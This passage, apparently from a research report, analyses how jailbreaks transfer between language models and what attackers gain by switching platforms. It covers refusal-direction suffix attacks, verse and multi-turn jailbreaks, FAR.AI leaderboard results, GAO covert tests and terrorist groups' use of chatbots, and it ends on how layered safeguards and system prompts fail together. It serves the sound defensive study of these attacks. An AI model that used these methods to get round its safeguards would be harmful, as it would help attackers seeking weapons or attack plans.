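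The average transfer rate over the 13 attacks was about 22%, but individual attacks ranged from 3.7% to 43.4%. The most transferable attack, at 43.4%, exploits language models' tendency to continue a text consistently with its opening. Two attacks that embed the harmful request in an apparently harmless task reached 35.8% and 32.3%. The two attacks that Xu and colleagues class as exploiting model-specific flaws transferred less often, at 19.2% and 3.7%. These results are consistent with transfer depending on tendencies that most language models share.

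### Two explanations for transfer

Researchers offer two explanations for why a prompt developed on one company's model would work on another's. The first is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests that are mostly phrased in ordinary ways, so a model may not refuse a request in an unfamiliar form. If several developers leave out the same forms, their models will fail on the same prompts, even if the models differ in other ways. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that refusals weakened in every model family it tested when harmful prompts were written as verse. The Indian Express reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 systems this way.

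The second explanation is that models share weaknesses because they represent text internally in similar ways. Unlike the first, it implies that attacks should transfer better between models whose internal representations are more alike, even when the similarity is measured only on harmless text. Angell and colleagues tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which gives 380 pairs of source and target models.

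To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they listed its 100 neighbours, the other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours out of 100.

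Angell and colleagues then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts (33 attack strategies applied to 313 harmful requests) on every model. For each pair of models, they calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They defined strength as the prompt's average score over ten answers. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a random prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed on the target. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

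A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so attacks can transfer for other reasons too. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. The AUROC measures how well strength on the source model ranks the prompts, not how many succeed on the target, so a target that refuses almost everything could still have a high AUROC.

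Such a correlation could have another cause, such as overlapping training data, so Angell and colleagues tried to change the similarity directly. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher from another model family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's refusals, they mixed in refusals it had generated before the training. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

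Training made the two models more alike in all three pairs that Angell and colleagues tried. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful against the teacher, whether they came from the existing set of prompts or were newly developed on the student. This is the best evidence for the second explanation, since the student could not have learned the teacher's weaknesses from examples of them. However, the evidence covers only three pairs of open-weight models without filters. Transfer also did not rise in step with measured similarity, so the training may have changed something else as well. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at a single layer.

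Developers of hosted models cannot prevent this kind of imitation by refusing harmful requests, because a user can collect harmless answers without breaking any rule about dangerous content. Filters against distillation, which Anthropic already runs on some models, may therefore also help limit the transfer of jailbreaks.

Ball and colleagues looked at what happens inside a model when an attack carries over. They developed 10,000 nonsense suffixes on each of four open-weight models, 100 for each of 100 harmful questions, and tried them on the other questions. Their analysis relies on the refusal direction. To find it, one averages a model's activations over harmful prompts, does the same for harmless prompts, and subtracts the second average from the first:

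v = mean(harmful activations) − mean(harmless activations)

The further a prompt's activations lie along the direction v, the more the model treats the prompt as something to refuse. The suffix push is how far a suffix moves the activations back along v. It equals a·v − a′·v, where a and a′ are the activations without and with the suffix.

In all four models, a stronger push was associated with more transfer. When the push was considered on its own, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with odds of success 3.6 to 35 times higher, depending on the model. When Ball and colleagues combined several factors, the push remained the strongest predictor in three of the four models. The exception was Vicuna, an older model, where how strongly the original question had already activated refusal was a better predictor. How similar two questions were in meaning explained less than 5% of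 the variation in success, so a tester can't assume that a suffix will work on a question because it worked on a similar one.

Ball and colleagues also changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a stronger push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below 1.4% at stronger settings. The push therefore seems to be a cause of success, but not one that an attacker can increase at will. Most of this evidence concerns transfer between questions on the same model. The study examined transfer between models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but too few attacks succeeded in the other direction to show any pattern.

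The two explanations are compatible. Gaps in refusal training can explain why a model fails to recognise a disguised request, and similar representations can explain why another model fails on the same disguise. Angell and colleagues claim only that jailbreaks are not *merely* a matter of training that fails to cover unusual inputs. But their experiments make it hard to argue that every jailbreak exploits an isolated mistake by one developer.

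Studies disagree on whether an attack's strength on the source model predicts how well it transfers. Wu and colleagues compared two searches. The one for effective, stable attacks generally did better when optimised on the target itself, but the other transferred better to every target. They conclude that strength on the source may not be enough to predict transfer. The studies compare different things, since Angell and colleagues ranked prompts within a fixed collection, whereas Wu and colleagues compared two ways of producing them. A search that pushes too hard on one model may begin to exploit details that other models lack, but neither study tested this.

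### Using transfer to screen prompts

If jailbreaks carry over from large models to small ones, a defender can test prompts on a small model first. Cai and colleagues built a filter on this idea. A tiny draft model receives the prompt and writes 20 answers that the user never sees. A classifier then checks each answer together with the prompt. If it flags more than 15% of the answers (at least four), the service refuses the request without running the large model.

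The draft models have about 125 and 135 million parameters, compared with 14 to 72 billion for the models they protect. Their drafts can be poor answers, as long as they are harmful more often after a jailbreak than after an ordinary prompt. In the tests, harmless prompts almost never led to harmful drafts.

With the better of the two draft models, the filter reduced the share of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone, and by 17.4% compared with running it on the large model's finished answer. The filter took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, slightly longer than the prompt-only check. Waiting for the full answer took up to 8.8 seconds with Phi-3 and more than five minutes with Qwen1.5.

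These averages hide large differences between attacks. Compared with the prompt-only check, the filter cut missed attacks by 57% for prompts produced by a gradient-based search, which uses the model's internal calculations to choose each change. The reduction was only 7.7% for prompts produced by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects whole prompts. This fits the transfer rates, because a filter that relies on transfer will miss attacks that transfer badly. The gradient-based prompts transferred to small models up to 88% of the time, while the genetic-algorithm prompts peaked at 53% and mostly stayed below 20%.

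The filter also wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless prompts, as did the classifiers it was compared with. Anthropic's researchers aimed for 0.1%, though the two test sets differ. On a service with millions of users, a rate near 2% would interrupt many people.

Cai and colleagues tested the filter with three older large models: Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. They argue that an adaptive attacker would struggle to fool the draft model and the large model together, because the two split text into tokens differently. That may hold for nonsense strings, but it is less convincing for a request that takes reasoning to understand, since the tiny draft model may not understand it and so write something harmless.

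### What a low transfer rate leaves open

A low transfer rate shows that a given set of prompts, developed on one model, seldom works unchanged on another. This is useful to know because many people copy jailbreaks written by others. The rate does not show which layer stopped the prompts. A hosted model's low rate may be due to a filter, even if the model behind it is as easy to jailbreak as the source model, and platforms differ considerably in the filters they use.

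A transfer test doesn't show how well the target would resist an attack made for it. One of the attacks Xu and colleagues tested works over several messages and adjusts to the model's replies. When they ran it separately against ten models, it succeeded on between 25% and 79.5% of attempts, including 35.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They measure how evenly an attack works across models by squaring each model's share of the total success and adding up the squares. With ten models, the lowest possible value is 0.10, for an attack that works equally well on all of them, and this one scored 0.11. Although the method worked on every model, its average transfer ratio was only 0.62, meaning the finished prompts lost more than a third of their effect when moved to another model.

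The open-weight results in Wu and colleagues' table suggest how much tailoring an attack to its target can add. Attacks optimised on Llama-3.1-8B itself succeeded 54.0% of the time, almost 13 percentage points more than the transferred attacks, but tailoring brought no gain on Mistral-7B. There is no such comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its 20.8% could be close to the maximum for this kind of attack or well below it. To find out, a tester would need to run the copied prompts first, then allow a fixed number of rewordings for each model, and report the two rates separately.

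## What an attacker gains by choosing among platforms

How much a user gains by moving between platforms depends on how often jailbreaks succeed on each platform and whether they succeed for the same requests on all of them.

### The chance that at least one platform complies

In this example, three platforms comply with 20.8%, 29.5% and 36.2% of a set of jailbreak prompts. These percentages are Wu and colleagues' transfer rates for three hosted models that are now outdated, so they are only illustrative.

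Suppose the failures are independent, which means that a refusal on one platform tells the attacker nothing about the next. The chance that all three refuse a prompt is the product of their refusal rates, and the chance that at least one complies is the remainder:

1 − (0.792 × 0.705 × 0.638) = 0.644

If the three platforms' failures are independent, an attacker who tries all three succeeds about 64% of the time. If the failures overlap fully, every prompt that works on either of the stronger platforms also works on the weakest, so trying all three is no better than trying only the weakest, and the attacker succeeds 36.2% of the time. If no prompt works on more than one platform, the three rates add up to 86.5%. Because many jailbreaks work on more than one model, the figure for real platforms is probably between 36% and 64%.

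Overlap has the opposite effect inside a single platform, where an attack has to get past every layer. If three layers miss 20.8%, 29.5% and 36.2% of attacks, about 2% get through when the misses are independent and 20.8% when they overlap fully. Diversity between layers therefore helps the defender, even though diversity between platforms helps an attacker who can switch. If all developers adopted the same defences, an attacker would gain less from switching, but a jailbreak that beat one platform would probably beat the others too.

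The formula also shows that one careful developer can do little to reduce the attacker's overall chance of success. If the strongest of the three platforms became impossible to jailbreak, that chance would fall from 64% to 55% under independence. Halving the weakest platform's failure rate would lower it about as much, to 54%. Under full overlap, perfecting the strongest platform would change nothing, but halving the weakest platform's rate would lower the attacker's chance to 29.5%.

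### The same attacks on four flagship models

FAR.AI's leaderboard allows a fairly direct comparison between developers, because Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on every model. They built the attacks from 67 components, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They adapted most of the components from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from components that tend to work in practice, without tailoring them to any particular model.

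The team tried these 1,500 attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To limit expense, they tested in stages. An attack first had to succeed on half of 8 requests in a domain, then on half of 24 others, and finally on three quarters of all 72. Attacks that passed the last stage counted as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain. The table counts each attack once per model, however many domains it worked in.

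| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Across the ten combinations of domain and weaker model, the expert attacks tended to succeed more often where the random attacks did (a rank correlation of 0.93). The expert therefore seems to have exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than found new ones. A developer could use a low-effort random search to learn which domains need work.

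The counts also limit what an attacker could gain by using both of the weaker models. Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 must have been universal on both, though perhaps in different domains. This minimum doesn't show that the two models share weaknesses, because independent failures would produce an overlap of about 178. An attacker who already had the 385 attacks that work on Grok 4.5 could gain at most 115 more by adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none by adding the other two models.

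Neither of the weaker models had a universal jailbreak in biology. This was an improvement for Grok, since the expert had found ten such jailbreaks against its predecessor, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, but the technical report's figures don't support that for universal jailbreaks.

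Filters are a likely reason for the better results in biology. Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the API rejected it before the model wrote anything. Gemini's API rejected at least 97% of the biology requests but almost none in the other four domains. Grok's rejected more than 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and few or none elsewhere. These rates apply to undisguised requests, so they don't measure how often the filters caught the jailbreaks.

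The two models that withstood every attack were also protected in different ways. Anthropic's API rejected every undisguised request to Claude Fable 5 in all five domains. OpenAI's API rejected most undisguised requests to GPT-5.6 Sol in biology and cyber, but at most a fifth in each of the other three domains, where the protection must have come mainly from the model's refusal training or from later filters.

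Plain repetition rarely worked. At least one of the ten attempts succeeded for 15 of the 360 requests on Grok 4.5, for one request each on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for none on Claude Fable 5.

The search may have missed some jailbreaks even though it found none. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all possible combinations would work. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000. The test also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies.

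### What the cost estimates mean

The $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on random search for each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found may be minor variants of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which discounts near-duplicates, for an attacker who tries candidates one at a time, drops unpromising ones early and stops at the first reliable one. Outside biology, this estimate is $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the early screening would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

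The two methods give different results for Grok 4.5's weakest domain. By the simple average, cyber was the cheapest to break at $24, but by the second method it was the most expensive of the four at $206. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks resembled each other. The order of the models is more stable than the dollar figures. Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest, whichever settings the team chose for the second method.

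All the estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the labour of building it, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a lower limit. FAR.AI is 95% confident that an attacker using its method would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

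### One message or a whole conversation

The weakest platform can depend on how the attacker works. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI under two kinds of attack. They sent each model 2,006 separate single-turn prompts. They also recorded 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models, where the attacker could respond to the model's answers. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that the models' own safeguards are not enough.

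Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the single-turn test and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the multi-turn test. The table shows the eight models whose two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, along with Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
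| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

An attacker using a single prompt would do best on Amazon's Nova Micro, while one using a whole conversation would do best on Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini 3 Pro looks safer than Nova 2 Lite in the single-turn test but is about nine times as easy to jailbreak in the multi-turn test. A company that compared models on single-turn results alone could easily choose one that is more vulnerable over a conversation.

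The Nova results seem odd, since an attacker who can continue the conversation should succeed at least as often as one who can't. This is probably because the two tests used different attacks. Cisco's researchers deliberately included prompts with high success rates in their collection, so the gap between a model's two rates doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation.

Attack success depended more on the model than on the type of attack. Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five families, whose average success rates ranged only from about 20% to 30%. Within each family, success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. If this holds more generally, an attacker who has little success on one platform may gain more by switching platforms than by learning a new technique.

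An attacker can also gain by changing a setting. Half as many multi-turn attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on as with reasoning off. An attacker who can choose the setting has, in effect, two platforms at one company, and an auditor who tests only one setting may miss the weaker one.

Conley and Chang tested older models than those on FAR.AI's leaderboard, without the system prompts and filters that a finished product might add. Their prompts also cover less serious content, such as profanity. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often someone would get help with a weapon from these companies' current services.

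These figures are still useful for estimating what rotation adds once an attacker knows which platform is weakest. If failures are independent, an attacker who tries the same multi-turn attack on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off has about a 98% chance of succeeding on at least one. The chance is 88% on Grok alone, so trying the other three adds only ten percentage points.

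### The US government's covert tests

For *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), the GAO tested commercial platforms as a customer would use them, without telling the developers. According to MeriTalk (2026), the agency dated the report 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November. Investigators used survey and web-traffic data to choose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

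All four platforms resisted at first, for instance by refusing requests. The investigators got past each one's safeguards and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours per platform. They checked this information through research, site visits and consultations with experts, and judged the resulting plans largely viable. But they did not test every instruction, and IBTimes UK mentions errors in the answers, including inaccurate maps. To avoid helping imitators, the GAO withheld the prompts and techniques and did not disclose which platform produced which plan.

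A patient user can ignore any number of refusals and keep the few answers that help. One company reviewed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts and told the GAO that its model had refused about a third of them, given harmless answers to another third, and steered others towards something less harmful. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still got the information they were after.

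The companies' monitoring did not stop the tests either. One company suspended an account after the testing ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories, though the GAO could not determine whether safeguards or technical errors caused the removals.

The GAO agreed with Anthropic that its tests covered a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not allow comparisons between platforms. It also had no control group using ordinary web searches, so the tests can't show how much the chatbots added. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators'.

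All four companies told the GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said its moderation depends on the type of account, and that paid US accounts like the GAO's count as lower risk than free or foreign ones. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), which carried the Associated Press's account, reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The company said it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail.

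OpenAI took the requests behind 325 ChatGPT responses and replayed them on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. It also refused the prompts behind the three responses that OpenAI thought had broken its policies. Nobody outside the company has verified these results. A replay is also an easier test than the original, because the investigators wrote their prompts for the older model and would have tried different ones if Astra had refused them in the spring.

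The GAO did not test prompt rotation, since its investigators never took a refused request from one platform to another. They eventually succeeded on every platform, so switching could have saved them time but was not necessary.

This doesn't necessarily contradict FAR.AI's finding that two of the four developers' models withstood every attack. FAR.AI tested newer models than the GAO did, used attacks fixed in advance, and counted only methods that worked on three quarters of the requests in a domain. The GAO's investigators could change their approach after every refusal and needed only enough answers for one plan. A model that does well in FAR.AI's test can still be jailbroken by someone who keeps trying for hours.

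### Malicious users who worked with several models

Real cases show that malicious users work with several models, but seldom show why they switch between them. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

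The user's other messages described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff, which ran Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show whether one of these models or the staff themselves wrote the plan that ChatGPT had refused to write. It does show that the refusal failed to stop the campaign, and that the user came back to ChatGPT for a part of the work that looked harmless.

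The campaign achieved little. OpenAI found videos with single-digit view counts and posts that mostly attracted no response, and the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Safeguards outside the AI models probably limited the harm more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

OpenAI concludes that malicious users may choose different models for different stages of their work. This division of labour can happen without any refusal. Someone might use one model for translation because it writes well, and another for planning because it runs on a private computer. An investigator would need to find the same request on two services to establish that a user was rotating prompts, and can't do that with one company's logs alone.

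Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, found wider use of several platforms by Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, and its rival ISWAP, the Islamic State's West African branch. She interviewed 27 former members of the two groups for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, which Cambridge's Programme on AI Science & Policy published in July 2026. According to Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek and got around some of the safeguards.

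Juelich told AFP that the groups had dedicated AI units and trained members to use chatbots (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). In a statement quoted in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she called for safeguards to be tested against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". Most tests, including FAR.AI's, are closer to simulating one person with a fixed list of prompts. When members share what works, only one of them has to find out which platform answers a given kind of request.

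The interviews are limited as evidence. ADF Magazine notes that the former members were last involved with the groups in 2024, so they were describing models far weaker than today's, with older safeguards. Juelich conducted the interviews in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), so the former members were also recalling events from a year or more earlier. The use of five platforms also doesn't prove that members switched because one had refused. Juelich describes the groups' use of AI as still conventional, though some former members said their group had considered mass-casualty weapons, as quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

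### How far the weakest platform sets everyone's security

The arithmetic supports FAR.AI's argument that the weakest models largely determine everyone's security, but only if every platform can do what the attacker needs and the attacker can switch between them without expense, effort or risk.

The time needed to switch platforms is probably a small obstacle. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. If one platform takes 7 hours and another takes 10 minutes, switching to the second saves time unless opening an account and learning how it responds takes nearly 7 hours. The attacker first has to find out which platform is easier to jailbreak, and a public ranking such as FAR.AI's speeds up that search. FAR.AI limited the risk by leaving details of the successful jailbreaks out of its public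 report.

Detection matters more, but only if it stops the attacker everywhere. Suppose that on each platform an attacker has a 30% chance of success, a 10% chance of being caught and permanently stopped on every platform, and a 60% chance of a refusal that leaves them free to try the next one. Over three platforms, the chance of success is 0.3 + (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3), or about 59%. Without detection, it would be 66%. If the chance of being caught rose to 30% per platform, the overall chance of success would fall to 47%.

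These numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that being caught once ends the whole attempt. Suspending an account doesn't end it, because the user can open another or go to a competitor. The GAO's experience suggests that a suspension can also come too late. Nobody monitors a model the attacker runs on a private computer.

FAR.AI's ranking leaves out open-weight models of this kind, so the weakest model an attacker can reach may not be on it. Davies found them about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. To prepare their own test, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests and write the sample answers for grading. Proprietary models often refused to rate the requests, so the researchers used other open-weight models instead. Their purpose was legitimate, but they moved the work to models that would comply, as a rotating attacker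 does.

The most serious objection to the weakest-platform argument is that the weakest platform may give worse help. A small difference in accuracy can matter a great deal in a long task. If a plan needs ten correct answers and the user can't spot mistakes, a model that is right 95% of the time completes it in about 60% of cases, while one that is right 80% of the time completes it in about 11%. For such a task, an attacker may prefer spending hours on a well-defended model to spending minutes on a poor one.

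A jailbreak can also make a good model's answers worse, as Cunningham and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable, and they warn developers not to rely on it. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers they obtained were accurate, so their counts measure the models' willingness to help more than the value of the help.

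The argument is therefore strongest for requests that many models can answer well, such as drafting propaganda or explaining a common hacking technique. For harder requests, the attacker's chances depend on the most weakly defended platform among those capable enough to help, which can differ by subject. In FAR.AI's July tests, an attacker seeking a universal jailbreak on a flagship model could have found one for chemistry or cyber on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same 1,500 attacks produced none for biology on any of the four flagship models tested.

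## What refusal training, system prompts and classifiers have in common

What the layers of a stack have in common partly determines whether they miss the same attacks. Hong and colleagues sort detection methods by whether they examine the prompt, the answer or the model's internal state. Even in a stack that covers all three, a single cause may make two layers fail at once. An auditor can look for such causes by asking, for each pair of layers, what would make both fail.

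### Common-cause failure

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several components that should back each other up. If a plant runs two cooling pumps on the same power supply, a power cut stops both, however well built they are. Engineers often describe the problem with a number β, the share of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with its backup. If each component fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

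βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two pumps each fail 1% of the time. Without shared causes, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of those double failures.

Copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so software engineers tried giving one specification to separate teams and running the resulting programs side by side. With three versions, two correct ones can outvote a faulty third, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains. The method relies on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written at two universities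 from the same specification.

They ran each program on one million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes their conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers claimed the result only for the one problem their programmers had solved. But the programmers had worked separately, so something other than shared code must have made their programs fail together.

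Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation in 1985, which is that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, define the difficulty of an input, θ, as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For two programs picked independently, the chance that both fail on a random input is

mean(θ²) = (mean θ)² + variance(θ)

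Multiplying the two failure rates gives only (mean θ)², so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than this product. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the variance is difficult to estimate, so the model is more useful for explaining why failures coincide than for predicting how often they will.

The same argument applies to safeguards. Suppose half of all harmful requests are easy to recognise, and two layers with no parts in common each miss 2% of these and 38% of the other half, or 20% overall. If the layers miss requests independently within each half, 0.04% of the easy requests and 14.4% of the hard ones get past both, which averages 7.2%. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give only 4%.

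*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs built by different methods and showed that these differences make joint failures less likely. In the example, if the requests that were hard for one layer were easy for the other, both would miss only 0.76%, less than if they failed independently.

An attacker can undo some of this benefit. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that reliability models of this kind assume inputs arrive in a fixed pattern, but an attacker chooses them. Someone who has learned which requests are hard for both layers will send only those, and both layers will then miss 14.4% of them.

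Testing is also a poor way to prove independence when failures are rare. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires. A developer who multiplies several small miss rates and claims that one attack in a million gets through has the same problem, since checking the claim would take millions of attacks.

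### Refusal training and the system prompt

Refusal training and the system prompt take effect through the same network. An operating system enforces an administrator's privileges in code. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a chat model has only learned to give the system prompt priority, so mistakes or manipulation can upset that priority. An input that shifts the network's behaviour could therefore weaken its trained refusals and its obedience to the system prompt at the same time.

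Models can fail to follow a system prompt even when the user isn't trying to override it. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules, each telling the model to write certain text under certain conditions. The user's messages triggered the rules without contradicting them. All five models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. Real system prompts in the researchers' collection contained 5.1 such rules on average. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may be able to follow more rules. But an operator who adds a new safety rule after every incident may be making the model less likely to follow the earlier ones.

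Conflicts between the operator and the user are a harder test. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Control Illusion* that six leading models did not consistently prioritise the system prompt over the user's message, even when the two conflicted only about formatting. The models favoured certain kinds of instruction regardless of which message contained them.

Newer models do better on average, but they differ widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with a rule in the system prompt. The models kept to the rule 84.6% of the time, compared with a pass rate of 96.6% on similar tasks without a conflict. GPT-5.4 reached 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. Models obeyed restrictions on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time, but a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time.

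McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, a security company. Most of their rules concern ordinary matters such as forbidden words, so the percentages measure how well models obey an operator, not how often they refuse dangerous requests. The user also gets only one message, so the tests don't measure resistance to someone who keeps trying.

Adding a system prompt instruction to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance with the rule from 78.3% to 93.2% on a shared set of direct requests to break it. When the prompt also prescribed the exact refusal, compliance fell to 85%, partly because the model then had to produce that refusal to pass. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. Operators can gain a lot from rewording a rule, but they need to test the new wording on the model they use.

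Compliance with system prompts also depends on the language of the conversation. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures the share of its task score a model keeps when a lower-priority instruction contradicts the task. When users contradicted system prompts, models kept about 45% on average across languages. This average isn't comparable with that of McCauley and colleagues, because the tasks and models differ. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, also cites studies in which instructions became unstable over long conversations, when their order changed, or when the user's message contained certain social cues. Users, rather than operators, control most of these conditions.

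*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) is more relevant to jailbreaks than these results, which concern system prompts under ordinary pressure. It measured how much authority eight models give to the system prompt itself. It compared how often each model followed an instruction in the system prompt with how often it followed the same instruction when both conflicting instructions were in the user's message. Moving the instruction to the system prompt raised compliance by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, but lowered it by 29 and 26 points in two Llama models and by 15 points in Qwen2.5-7B.

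According to *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a user message in the style of a jailbreak cut compliance with the system prompt almost to zero in the two Llama models, but caused no comparable drop in the models that gave the system prompt extra authority. A single kind of input can disable the system prompt in some models. However, the experiment tested conflicts between pairs of instructions, so it doesn't show that the same message would also have disabled the models' trained refusals.

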